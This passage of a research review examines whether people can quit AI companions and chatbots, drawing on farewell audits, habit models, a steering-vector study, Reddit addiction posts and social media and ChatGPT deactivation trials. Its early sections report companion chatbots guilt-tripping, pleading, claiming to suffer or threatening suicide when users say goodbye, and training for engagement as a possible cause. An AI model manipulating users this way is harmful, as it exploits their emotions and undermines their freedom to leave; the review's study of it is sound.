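The two people who faced the most emotional farewells left, and the third went back because the product appealed to him. Three cases can't establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that the most disturbing messages are the most likely to keep people.

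A sample of 16 can show that these behaviours occur on several platforms and how they feel to some users, but not how common they are or how often they stop anyone from leaving. Chen and Hiniker recruited participants through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and also contacted people who had posted publicly about their relationships, so casual users are probably underrepresented. Participants chose which excerpts to share in response to prompts about key moments, and dramatic moments are easier to remember than uneventful goodbyes. Six of the 16 relationships had ended, but this doesn't show how often users quit, because the researchers deliberately recruited people in both current and past relationships. The study also had no comparison group of users whose companions let them leave without resistance.

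### Where the clinging comes from

Chen and Hiniker describe the companions as designed to hold on to users, but the chats they collected can't establish that this was intended, because a company's instructions, its training methods or a model's imitation of fiction could each produce the same words. De Freitas and colleagues say they do not know which of these is responsible, or whether the designers are aware of how common the behaviour is.

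The simplest possibility is that a company tells its chatbot to discourage people from leaving. Training could also produce this behaviour without anyone asking for it. If developers reward a model for replies that keep users chatting, pleas and questions will tend to score higher, and the model will produce more of them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) lists such training among several possible causes of the behaviour, all presented as hypotheses to be tested. It notes that the developers of XiaoIce, a popular chatbot, explicitly optimised it for engagement.

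Fiction is a third possible source. The text that language models learn from presumably includes many jealous lovers, and a model playing a romantic partner may imitate them. Knox and colleagues quote an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a married journalist in 2023, "You're not happily married, because you're not happy." Microsoft had little to gain from a search engine breaking up a marriage, so imitation seems a more likely explanation than a sales strategy. The replies in which a chatbot grabs the user's arm also read like role-play.

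Some users want a companion that objects when they leave. Character.AI has hosted a character called "possessive boyfriend", and Rauh and colleagues report that an app called Linky has a whole category for "Yandere" characters, whose love is obsessive and sometimes violent. A user who picks such a character has in a sense asked for an emotional goodbye, although the woman whose companion threatened suicide had not knowingly asked for one. When a company sets up a category for possessive characters, their reaction to a goodbye is part of both the fiction and the commercial design.

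The manipulative replies in the audit appeared after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship. User-made characters can't explain all of them, because 31% of Replika's replies were manipulative, and Replika offers its own companion rather than a catalogue of characters. But the companies don't seem to have carefully tuned their apps' farewells to keep people talking. The curiosity hook worked best by far, yet it appeared in only about 6% of all farewells on the five apps. The claim to suffer was more common, even though it kept people talking for less time and made them want to quit. A company that had tested its farewells as De Freitas did would probably have chosen differently. The manipulative replies could still come from a general instruction to be affectionate or from training that rewards long conversations.

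Outsiders could narrow down the cause of the clinging by having the same underlying model play the same character with and without a company's instructions and extra training. If the clinging appeared only with the company's instructions and training, fiction alone could not be the cause. Either way, a company can look for the behaviour and try to remove it, and one companion app, Flourish, answered 200 farewells without it. Replika was in De Freitas's audit, which the Harvard Gazette covered in September 2025, and two months later its chatbot was still asking Rauh and colleagues why they wanted to cancel.

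## Do habit and dependence stop people who want to quit?

The young man in Chen and Hiniker's interviews decided to quit Kindroid, but he kept returning because he wanted it back. He faced no threats or pleas to stay. The word "addiction", often used to explain such failures, covers several conditions, and not all of them make quitting hard.

### Habit, self-control, dependence and addiction

Psychologists use "habit" to mean an automatic response to a cue, such as opening a chatbot on getting into bed. Economists use the term more broadly, for any process by which past use makes future use more attractive. A self-control problem is a gap between plans and actions, as when someone plans to use an app less the next day but then uses it as much as ever. Dependence means relying on something so heavily that stopping causes distress or leaves a need unmet. These can occur separately. A commuter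 who does a crossword on the train every morning may drop it painlessly after changing jobs. Someone who talks to an AI companion only once a week may still miss it badly.

People can fail to quit without having a clinical disorder. The World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, ICD-11, recognises a gaming disorder, in which people lose control over their gaming, put it ahead of other activities and continue despite harm, typically for at least a year. The American manual, DSM-5, recognises gambling disorder on similar grounds but not social media addiction, according to *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song. AI addiction is not a clinical diagnosis either (UBC News, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, 2026).

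Habits, in the sense of behaviour that has become automatic, can take weeks or months to form. In *How are habits formed* (2010), Phillippa Lally and colleagues at University College London asked 96 volunteers to do something simple every day in the same situation, such as drinking water with lunch, and to rate how automatic it felt. Automaticity rose quickly, then levelled off. Among participants who showed this pattern clearly, the median time to get close to the plateau was 66 days, with individual estimates ranging from 18 to 254 days. These were deliberate and mostly healthy acts, and using a rewarding app may become automatic sooner. Still, most chatbot experiments last less than 66 days, so they may end before a habit has fully formed.

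### How past use raises present use

The best evidence on how habit and self-control problems combine comes from social media. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tracked the phones of 1,933 American adults for about three months in 2020 for *Digital Addiction*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

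The researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their time on the apps over three weeks. These people used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the other participants, a reduction of 39%. They still used them for 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and for 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had weakened people's habit of using them.

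Allcott and colleagues explain this with a "habit stock", a running total of past use that gradually fades. If $x_t$ is the minutes of use per day in three-week period $t$, and $s_t$ is the habit stock at the start of that period, a simplified version of their model is

$$s_{t+1} = \rho\,(s_t + x_t)$$

$$x_t = a + \lambda s_t + g$$

The first equation updates the habit stock. Each period's use adds to it, and a share $\rho$ of the total, about 0.30, carries over into the next period. The second equation gives current use. The term $a$ is the use that a person with no habit would choose in advance, $\lambda s_t$ is the use that habit adds (with $\lambda$ about 1.15), and $g$ is the use that temptation adds in the moment. Temptation here represents what economists call present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate pleasure.

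For the average participant, the estimates divide the 153 minutes into 54 minutes of underlying demand, 75 minutes of habit and 24 minutes of temptation. But temptation also increases use indirectly, by strengthening the habit. Suppose someone would use the apps for 105 minutes a day without temptation, and temptation then starts to add 24 minutes. After three weeks, the extra use has strengthened their habit, so the increase grows to about 33 minutes in the next three weeks and 38 in the three weeks after that. It eventually levels off at about 48 minutes, double the initial effect of temptation. Those 48 minutes are 31% of 153, which gives the paper's main estimate that people would use these apps 31% less without self-control problems.

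On these figures, habit alone would not keep people coming back for long. If someone stopped completely, 30% of the habit would remain after three weeks and 9% after six, so the pull of habit would fall from 75 minutes of daily use to about 22 and then 7. But temptation would not fade, and giving in to it would start to rebuild the habit. These estimates are a large extrapolation, because the participants cut down rather than quit, and the equations leave out craving and withdrawal.

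### Plans that people do not keep

The estimate of temptation comes from a second part of the experiment. Allcott and colleagues gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps. New limits took effect the next day, and most people could not override them immediately. Use was optional, but in the final weeks 78% of those who had the tool still kept limits tight enough to restrict their normal use. Access to the tool reduced average use by 22 minutes a day. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks, which would make little sense if they were already using their phones as they wished.

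People also underestimated their future use. Participants with neither payments nor limits used the apps for about six minutes a day more than they had predicted, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. The researchers estimate from this gap that people foresee only about three-quarters of their temptation. Someone who underestimates temptation may rely on willpower instead of blocking an app or deleting an account.

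Participants understood habit better but hardly acted on it. They predicted fairly accurately that their use would stay lower after the payments ended. Those who knew that payments would start in three weeks could have made the paid period easier by cutting down early, but they made only about 12% of the early reduction that the model predicts for someone who takes full account of habit. A user who plans to give up a chatbot next month might make the same mistake by carrying on as usual until then.

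People vary widely around the average of 31%. According to Allcott and colleagues, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The estimate is also uncertain. The model predicts that time limits should reduce use more and more as the habit fades, but in the experiment their effect shrank slightly. Participants had answered online advertisements early in the pandemic, and the researchers guided them through setting limits. But most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave a higher estimate.

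Using an app more than intended is also a much milder problem than being unable to leave it. The participants gave up almost two-fifths of their use for $2.50 an hour, and the researchers estimated that overuse cost each person only about $4.62 over three weeks. The researchers did not ask anyone to quit, and they did not study chatbots. Chatbots may be less tempting than social media because they have no feed to scroll and no friends to keep up with, but they reply at once on any subject the user likes.

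### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes they no longer much enjoy. If chatbots had this effect, boredom would be less likely to make people quit, because they could tire of a companion and still feel drawn to it.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute tested this with 2,028 British adults in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They used a steering vector to make five versions of an open model, Llama 3.1, ranging from strongly relationship-seeking to cold and formal. A steering vector is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. Adding it strengthens the trait, and subtracting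 it weakens it. A relationship-seeking model shows personality, simulated feeling and personal interest in order to build a bond.

Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to discuss emotional and personal topics and the other half to debate British policy. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session.

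The appeal of the relationship-seeking models looked partly like a novelty effect. After the first conversation, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding models on a 100-point scale, but by the 20th the lead had shrunk to 4 points. About half of the change came from people growing tired of the relationship-seeking models, and the rest came from people growing to like the relationship-avoiding ones. People never rated the relationship-seeking models more helpful overall.

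The main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each week, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were over for the week. Averaged over the month, users of relationship-seeking models scored 6 points higher than users of relationship-avoiding ones. Separation distress also rose in every group by about 2 points a week, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking models. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Meanwhile, participants came to feel less understood by the chatbot, so the growing sadness did not reflect a deepening sense of connection.

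At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, yet 44% chose to do it. Those who said goodbye reported more separation distress than those who left at once, averaging 65.6 points against 35.9. Participants had twice the odds of saying goodbye as people who had talked to the AI only once, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to these two groups. Some of the goodbyes may have been politeness. On average, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking models than to relationship-avoiding ones.

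Kirk and colleagues then looked at how liking and wanting had changed for each person:

| Change over four weeks | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liking and wanting both rose | 45.2% |
| Wanting rose while liking fell | 23.0% |
| Liking and wanting both fell | 18.1% |
| Liking rose while wanting fell | 13.8% |

The researchers treat rising wanting combined with falling liking as a sign that dependency is forming. They estimate that using a relationship-seeking model rather than a relationship-avoiding one led to one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people. Their odds ratio implies an increase from roughly 21% of people to 25%. When they compared emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking model to political conversations with a relationship-avoiding one, they estimated one extra case for every 11 people, which implies an increase from roughly 18% to 27%.

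The 23.0% is not the share of people who were becoming addicted, because the classification depends on the direction of each trend and counts a small change as much as a large one. Wanting rose for 68.2% of participants and liking fell for 41.1%. If the two trends had been unrelated, about 28% of people would have shown both changes, which is more than actually did. The comparisons between models are more informative because the researchers assigned the models at random. They suggest that warmth and emotional conversation push some people towards wanting a chatbot more while liking it less, but that most people with this pattern would have shown it anyway.

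The analysis also measures wanting with a single question about sadness, and people can feel sad about stopping something without finding it hard to stop. Nobody in the study was trying to quit, and the pay gave everyone a reason to come back. The results are better evidence that a bond can form within a month than that people would struggle to break it.

Attachment, enjoyment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked with the moderately relationship-seeking model, while the most intense version put people off. This gives users some protection against a chatbot that is too affectionate. But when the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the typical 2025 model was closer to the moderate version than to the intense one. A company that adjusted its chatbot to please users would probably also end up near the level of warmth that produced the most attachment.

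The month of conversations with a relationship-seeking model had no discernible effect on participants' emotional or social health. Their mood improved a little more after each conversation than with a relationship-avoiding model, but this benefit faded over the weeks. Leaving would therefore probably have done little harm to the well-being of people like these, even if it felt sad at the time.

### What people do when they are free to stop

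A smaller trial tested whether people actually kept using a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants were paid for the first 21 days and could then choose whether to continue.

Four weeks later, the researchers found that chatbot users were much less likely than word-game players to have continued. Of the 65 chatbot users who answered, 14 (22%) had used Replika again after the study ended, and 6 were still using it. Of the 65 word-game players who answered, 40 (62%) had carried on, and 26 were still playing.

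The comparison also shows that continued use is a poor sign of addiction, since presumably few of those 26 players badly wanted to quit Wordle. The trial is a weak test of what happens to people who become attached. The participants had not sought out a companion, and the researchers asked them not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which may have kept the conversations shallow. Three weeks is also well short of Lally's 66 days. Still, the trial shows that after three weeks of daily chats with a popular companion app designed to create a bond, most people were able to stop using it.

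Kirk's participants reported sadness and an interest in future companionship, whereas most of Guingrich and Graziano's simply left. These findings are compatible, because people do not always return to what they miss. Similarly, in a five-week experiment by Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, which Guingrich and Graziano summarise, people whom the researchers encouraged to talk to a chatbot about personal matters became more attached to it but not more dependent on it.

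### People who call themselves addicted

Trials of ordinary adults will include few people who are in serious trouble. For *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for such people on Reddit, analysing 334 posts and comments in which users of 14 forums described their own chatbot use as addictive. The researchers think people get hooked on getting exactly what they want with almost no effort, and call this the "AI genie" phenomenon.

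Shen and colleagues identified three types of addiction. The most common was escapist roleplay (125 cases), in which users became absorbed in stories they created with chatbot characters. Some said they had already been prone to excessive daydreaming and that the chatbot made their fantasies more vivid. Pseudosocial companion users (86 cases) had become attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and many mentioned loneliness. Users in an epistemic rabbit hole (13 cases) could not stop asking questions. One felt anxious at the thought of going back to Google because blog posts took so long to get to the point. The researchers did not assign a type to the other 110 entries.

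Of the 197 entries that described symptoms, 45 (23%) reported being unable to cut down or stop, which the researchers call relapse, and 38 reported distress when not using the chatbot. One user wrote, in words the researchers paraphrased to protect privacy, "Whenever I delete the app, I just redownload it." Another had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats but kept coming back. While trying to quit, two users dreamed about using a chatbot, and one of them woke up thinking their streak of abstinence was over.

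These accounts suggest that the practical steps of quitting are often easier than staying away. Deleting an app takes seconds, but so does reinstalling it. Some companies add an obstacle when people try to leave. Character.AI warned people deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared", which one user called manipulative. But the user who kept redownloading an app had no trouble deleting it. They felt very stressed, and only chatting with the AI brought relief. Another user's attempt to stop faltered because they wanted to look things up.

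In 79 entries, users said whether something they had tried had helped. The most common approach was to stop or cut down, often by deleting the app or account. Of the 28 people who tried this, 13 found it helpful and 15 did not. Replacing the chatbot seemed to work better if the replacement met the same need. Escapist roleplay users found hobbies or creative outlets, such as writing stories or role-playing with other people, helpful in 18 of 19 entries. Spending more time with real people helped all four of the pseudosocial companion users who tried it but none of the three escapist roleplay users. There were too few epistemic rabbit hole cases to show what works for those users.

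Those numbers are very small, and people may be more likely to post about a remedy that worked. The pattern still makes sense, because someone who constantly uses a chatbot to write stories about a television character loses a creative outlet when they quit, and dinner with friends doesn't replace it.

### Is it an addiction?

Some researchers doubt that chatbot addiction exists as a separate condition. Shen and colleagues cite critics who reviewed earlier work and found too little evidence of real harm or impaired functioning.

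Shen and colleagues reply that the Reddit accounts supply such evidence. In 63 of the 197 entries with symptoms, chatbot use had interfered with things like work, study or relationships. They also found that users' symptoms matched the standard components of behavioural addiction, including preoccupation, withdrawal and relapse. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had searched for posts about addiction and kept only those in which people described themselves as addicted. Such people are likely to describe symptoms of addiction whether or not a clinician would agree that they are addicted.

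Checklists of symptoms can also make ordinary behaviour look like illness. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, 84% of participants often or always had at least one experience that the researchers classed as a sign of moderate addiction, such as checking the phone immediately after waking up. 41% had at least one sign of severe addiction.

The critics are therefore right that the evidence for a distinct disorder is weak, but this does not prove that there is no addiction. The protection that leaving offers also does not depend on the diagnosis, because a person who has reinstalled the same app five times remains exposed to whatever it does, with or without a disorder.

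### How common is failed quitting?

No study here followed a representative group of chatbot users who had decided to quit, so any estimate has to be indirect. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, 6 of 65 people (9%) were still using Replika four weeks after the study. Even if all six had wanted to stop and could not, fewer than one in ten participants would have failed to quit, though the sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 19%. Some of the six were probably just enjoying the app, so among people who try a chatbot casually, the share who want to quit and cannot is probably no more than a few per cent.

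The share of people who struggle to quit could be far higher among those who have used a companion every day for a year. They have had time to form a habit, and users who disliked the product have already left. Kirk's results suggest that emotional conversations with a warm chatbot add to the risk, and such conversations are the main purpose of a companion app.

The Reddit posts cannot fill this gap, because they don't show how many people tried to quit. Forty-five accounts of relapse could come from 100 people who tried or from 100,000. Users who quit without difficulty have little reason to write about it, which makes failure look more common than it is. The posts also leave out users who never try to quit and those who failed but were too ashamed to post. The 23% relapse rate is a share of posts that mention symptoms, and it would change if the researchers searched for different words.

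Even a reliable figure for all users would not measure how likely an attempt to quit is to succeed. If, to use invented numbers, 60 out of 1,000 users try to quit and 30 of them fail, only 3% of all users have failed to quit, but half of the attempts have failed. The chain of conditions depends on the failure rate among attempts. Dependence can therefore be rare among users in general and still stop many of those who most need to quit.

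## What happens when people are paid to stop?

People who are about to quit an app are hard to find because few announce it. Researchers can instead pay users to stop for a set time and count how many do. Economists and psychologists have done this many times with social media, and in 2026 a Stanford-led team did it with ChatGPT.

### How a deactivation experiment works

The simplest way to study the effects of leaving a service is to compare its users with non-users, but the two groups may already differ because people choose whether to use it. If chatbot users turned out to be lonelier than non-users, chatbots might be making them lonely, or lonely people might be turning to chatbots. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, such as age and income.

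A deactivation experiment avoids this problem by recruiting only current users. Researchers find people who would stop for a certain payment, then randomly assign them to either a long break or a short one or none. The two groups should be alike at the start, so the break probably caused any later difference that is too large to be chance. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) compared this method with standard comparisons that lack random assignment, using the same users. The standard comparisons differed from the experimental results in unpredictable directions.

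Participants still know whether they have stopped using Facebook, because there is no placebo for it. People on a long break may say they feel better because they think the researchers hope to hear it. People who carry on as usual may lose interest and skip the surveys. Some newer trials therefore pay everyone to stop, one group for weeks and the other for a day or a week, so that both groups feel they are in the same kind of study. However, such a trial measures only the extra effect of the longer break.

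Many of these trials also measure willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give up the service. People might exaggerate it in the hope of a better offer, so economists often use a procedure that makes exaggeration pointless. Each person names a price, and a computer draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the person receives the full offer and has to stop. Otherwise nothing happens. Someone whose true minimum is $80 but who asks for $120 gains nothing if the offer is $150, and misses a payment they would have accepted if it is $100. Asking for $60 is no better, because they might have to stop for $70.

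The price matters for the argument about exit because it limits which harms will drive people out. Suppose a user would give up a chatbot for *W* dollars a week, and then discovers that it has been manipulating them in a way they would pay *h* dollars a week to avoid. Leaving is worth it only if

$$h > W$$

A user with a *W* of $25 who discovers manipulation that does them $10 worth of harm will sensibly stay. Awareness alone therefore doesn't get people to leave a product that is useful enough. A high *W* is also hard to interpret, because someone who demands $500 to give up an app for a month may get $500 worth of use from it, or may dread being without it.

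### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked roughly 2,700 American Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then randomly selected some of the users who had asked for less than $102 and paid them to deactivate.

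People who stopped using Facebook spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Their well-being rose slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Several weeks after the payments ended, they reported using Facebook on their phones about a fifth less than the control group.

They also wanted less money to stay away again. They may have overestimated how much they would miss Facebook, in which case many people who have never tried leaving may be overestimating it too. But the break may also have weakened their habit, which would lower the price even if their first estimate was right.

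The 2025 paper, which appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* in 2026, describes a far larger trial. Its main samples had 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, who all used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day. In autumn 2020 the researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the presidential election, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Meta, which owns both platforms, deactivated the accounts and measured use directly, though the independent academics had final authority over the analysis.

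During the five weeks when only the long-break groups were being paid to stay away, 15–20% of their members used the platform on a given day, compared with about 90% of the control groups. These users may have been the same people each day, who had given up on the $150, or a larger number who each logged in occasionally. The first seems more likely, because anyone who logged in lost the payment and then had no financial reason to stay away.

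A paid week off the platform had almost no visible effect on how many people in the control groups used it each day afterwards. About 90% had used it on any given day before the trial, and about 90% did so again after the week off.

Since some of the people on the long break did not stay away, comparing the two groups directly would understate the effect of stopping. Allcott and colleagues corrected for this with a method that, in its simplest form, divides one difference by another:

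$$\text{effect of stopping} = \frac{\text{difference in mood between the groups}}{\text{difference in how far the groups stayed away}}$$

The difference between the groups in staying off Facebook was 0.871, where 1 would mean that everybody on the long break stayed off completely while the control group used it as normal. After correcting for this incomplete compliance, the researchers estimate that stopping improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, which corresponds to an uncorrected difference between the groups of roughly 0.052 SD. The corrected figure applies only to people whom $150 kept away. It leaves out those who went back despite the money, for whom exit is least reliable as a safeguard.

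An improvement of 0.060 SD would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile of mood. Leaving Instagram improved mood by 0.041 SD, but this was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they tested. Women aged 18 to 24 gained more from leaving Instagram (0.111 SD), but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

People also spent most of the freed time on other apps. Among participants who let the researchers track their app use, those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on apps overall. Those who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it but did not significantly reduce their total app time. Somebody who gives up one app may therefore gain little time offline, and whether their exposure to manipulation falls depends on how manipulative the other apps are.

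All these results come from a highly self-selected group. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than one in 500 ended up in the main sample. Most never clicked on the invitation, so the low share doesn't show how many people would refuse $25 a week to leave. But people who already felt like taking a break were probably more likely to click.

### Craving and withdrawal

Withdrawal is distress, craving or restlessness that people feel after they stop using something and that fades with time. If it were common and severe among social media users, a break of a week or two should make most of them feel worse.

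On average, people's mental health improves slightly when they take a break from social media or restrict their use. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* (2026), a meta-analysis, pools 35 experiments with 7,160 participants, mostly of college age. Most of the breaks or restrictions lasted between one and three weeks. Depressive symptoms fell by 0.22 SD, anxiety by 0.19 and stress by 0.15. Fear of missing out, which the analysis combines with anxiety about being without a phone, fell by 0.14.

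These effects are much larger than those in the Meta trial, and the results varied widely between studies. The control groups in all the pooled experiments carried on without restrictions, so people who stopped could have scored higher because they hoped to feel better. Researchers also disagree about how to pool such trials. Christopher Ferguson's 2024 analysis of 27 studies concluded that the effects of social media were not statistically different from zero. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed it in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* and objected that Ferguson had not considered how long the breaks lasted. The dispute is over whether stopping helps people or makes little difference.

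Averages can hide a difficult few days, however, and the evidence on craving is mixed. *Effects of a 14-day social media abstinence on mental health and well-being* summarises a review by Fernandez and colleagues, which found that abstaining increased boredom and craving even as life satisfaction rose. In a one-week trial by Stieger and Lewetz, participants reported more craving, boredom and social pressure to go back, and about 60% used social media at least once during the week.

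Wadsley and Ihssen (2023), in *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects*, describe that trial and report that their own study had a different result. They asked students to stay off social media for a week. Besides asking about cravings, they tested how students reacted to social media icons compared with icons for maps or weather, and how much effort they would make to see social media, according to Nautilus' *Social Media Is Not Heroin*. They found no sign of withdrawal. The students felt slightly less sad and angry during the week but also had fewer positive emotions, the researchers write in The Conversation's *Why a social media detox may not be as good for you*. None of the students had sought clinical help for their social media use, so the result may not apply to people with serious problems.

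*Ecological momentary assessment in internet gaming disorder* (2026) did study people with a diagnosable problem. Their craving, stress and negative emotions were not significantly higher in a week of restricted gaming than in a normal week. The researchers note that in another study withdrawal symptoms were already declining after one day, so a weekly average could miss a brief rise at the start.

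Judging by these trials together, severe withdrawal probably doesn't explain most failures to stay off social media. The 60% who slipped in Stieger and Lewetz's trial may mostly have been bored, or curious about what their friends were doing. Boredom is easier to bear than drug withdrawal, but it doesn't reliably fade after a few days.

### When everyone else stays

Another reason to stay on social media is that your friends are there. Someone who leaves alone misses invitations and jokes, and may be worse off than if the platform had never existed. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured this among more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023).

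The researchers first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. Users wanted $59 on average. When the plan was for the students around them to deactivate too, users would have *paid* an average of $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. Instagram users wanted an average of $47 to leave alone, but would have paid $10 for everyone to leave.

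The TikTok figures imply a large penalty for being the only one to leave. Compared with everyone staying on TikTok, users value leaving alone at −$59 and everyone leaving together at +$28, so being the only one out is $87 worse than having everybody out. The researchers call this a collective trap, because many people use a product that they would prefer not to exist. Much of the $59 reflects the harm of being left out, so the figure doesn't show that users benefit from TikTok.

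Unlike people who quit social media, people who quit a chatbot leave no friends behind on it. ChatGPT is about as useful for planning a holiday however many other people use it, and a companion app's other users are mostly strangers. Chatbot users should therefore find it easier to leave individually, and the payment a single user would accept to stop should be a better guide to what the product is worth to them. Work may be an exception, because people who give up AI can fall behind colleagues who keep using it.

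### Two weeks without ChatGPT

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with 625 American ChatGPT users, run between May and July 2026. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. ChatGPT was their main assistant. They all used it for at least 15 minutes a day, had used it for at least a month, and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 participants to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day.

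A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI services. It also checked the list of recent conversations in each participant's ChatGPT account, which includes chats from other devices, so it could detect ChatGPT use on a phone but not prevent it. The researchers would learn that someone had used another assistant's phone app only if that person admitted it.

Most participants used AI for practical purposes. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4%, and a fifth said they had never used AI for social purposes. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

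Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the long-break group than in the one-day group. That would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. People on the long break also saw others in person more often (0.18 SD) and felt more socially supported (0.10 SD). They reported more social interactions in daily surveys, and the gap widened over the fortnight. They did not spend significantly more time socialising on average, although that gap also grew from day to day. Mood and broader well-being did not change significantly.

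Some participants said they had turned to people for help they would normally have got from AI, such as by asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Only 7.7% of the written answers from the long-break group mentioned this, and another 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. Little or no change in social life was reported in 42.3% of the answers, and worse or mixed interactions in 8.8%.

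Loneliness also fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but not among those who used it for more hours a day. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so removing it changes more of their day. However, long-standing users may differ from newer ones in other ways, because people chose when to start using it.

Two weeks after the trial, when everyone was free to use AI again, the long-break group was still less lonely, by 0.16 SD. The apparent growth in the benefit may not be real, because only 442 people answered the later survey and the researchers analysed it differently.

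These effects are small enough for chance or dropout to matter. The researchers chose a sample size that could detect an effect of at least 0.3 SD, three times the one they found. The p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the true effect could be close to zero.

Dropout was also uneven. By the final survey, 14% of the long-break group had left the study, compared with 26% of the one-day group, who had much less money at stake. If the people who left the one-day group were mostly those with busy social lives, the rest would be lonelier on average, and the long break would look beneficial even if it did nothing. Zhao and colleagues reweighted their data to allow for dropout and got similar estimates, but reweighting can correct only for differences they had measured.

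An OpenAI grant helped pay the participants, though the result is unflattering to the company. The researchers say they chose to study ChatGPT before receiving the money and that OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis.

For people who use AI mainly for practical tasks, two weeks without it seems to do little emotional harm and may make them slightly less lonely. Fear of feeling worse is therefore a poor reason for them to keep using it. People whose main confidant is a chatbot could react very differently, and the trial included few of them.

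### How many managed to stop?

Zhao and colleagues counted a participant as non-compliant if the software detected a ChatGPT message during the assigned break or the participant admitted to using any AI assistant. One message was enough. The results for everyone assigned to each group were as follows:

| | Two weeks | One day |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 306 | 319 |
| Finished the study and never slipped | 214 (70%) | 217 (68%) |
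| Finished the study but slipped | 49 (16%) | 20 (6%) |
| Left before the final survey | 43 (14%) | 82 (26%) |

The 70% success rate for the two-week break may understate how many people can give up AI for that long. The rate for a one-day break was only 68%, though a day is presumably easier. The measure counts as failures both people who used AI and people who stopped answering surveys, some of whom may have kept to their break. The success rate for the two-week break was therefore between 70%, if none of the 43 people who left that group kept to it, and 84%, if all of them did.

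Among the people who finished, 81% of the long-break group never slipped, compared with 92% of the one-day group. If every day had carried the same risk of slipping as the single day did, only about 29% would have lasted the fortnight (0.916¹⁴). Far more did, so the difficulty did not simply accumulate from day to day. People who slip may tend to do so early, while others find it easy to continue. The $80 bonus for a full fortnight was also a much stronger incentive than the $5.71 for a single day.

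In the invented example at the start, 80% of people who decided to leave managed to do so. The range of 70% to 84% includes that figure, but it measures compliance among participants who had a bonus for complying, a blocker on their browser and a fixed date when they could start again. Without these, fewer would probably have succeeded. But the standard was strict, since someone who asked ChatGPT one question on the ninth day counted as a failure. A person trying to escape a manipulative chatbot might do well enough despite an occasional slip.

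The trial also excluded anyone who would not stop for $40 a week, but the researchers do not report how many people turned down the money. They screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and report that 2,895 were willing. Some of the other 5,005 may have failed a different requirement, such as using Chrome, so fewer than 63% may have refused. The researchers also report that only 1,250 people met the screening criteria, without explaining how that number relates to the 2,895. The users who most need protection could be among those who wanted more than $40, and that group could be anywhere from a small minority to more than half of those screened.

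### After the payments ended

In the follow-up survey, the long-break group reported spending less time on AI than the one-day group (by 0.43 SD) and using it less intensively.

The effect was weaker in the logs. Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, members of the long-break group spent an average of 68 minutes less on ChatGPT in the two weeks after the trial than in the two weeks before it, or about five minutes less a day. They also sent about four fewer messages over the two weeks. None of the changes in logged use differed significantly from those in the one-day group.

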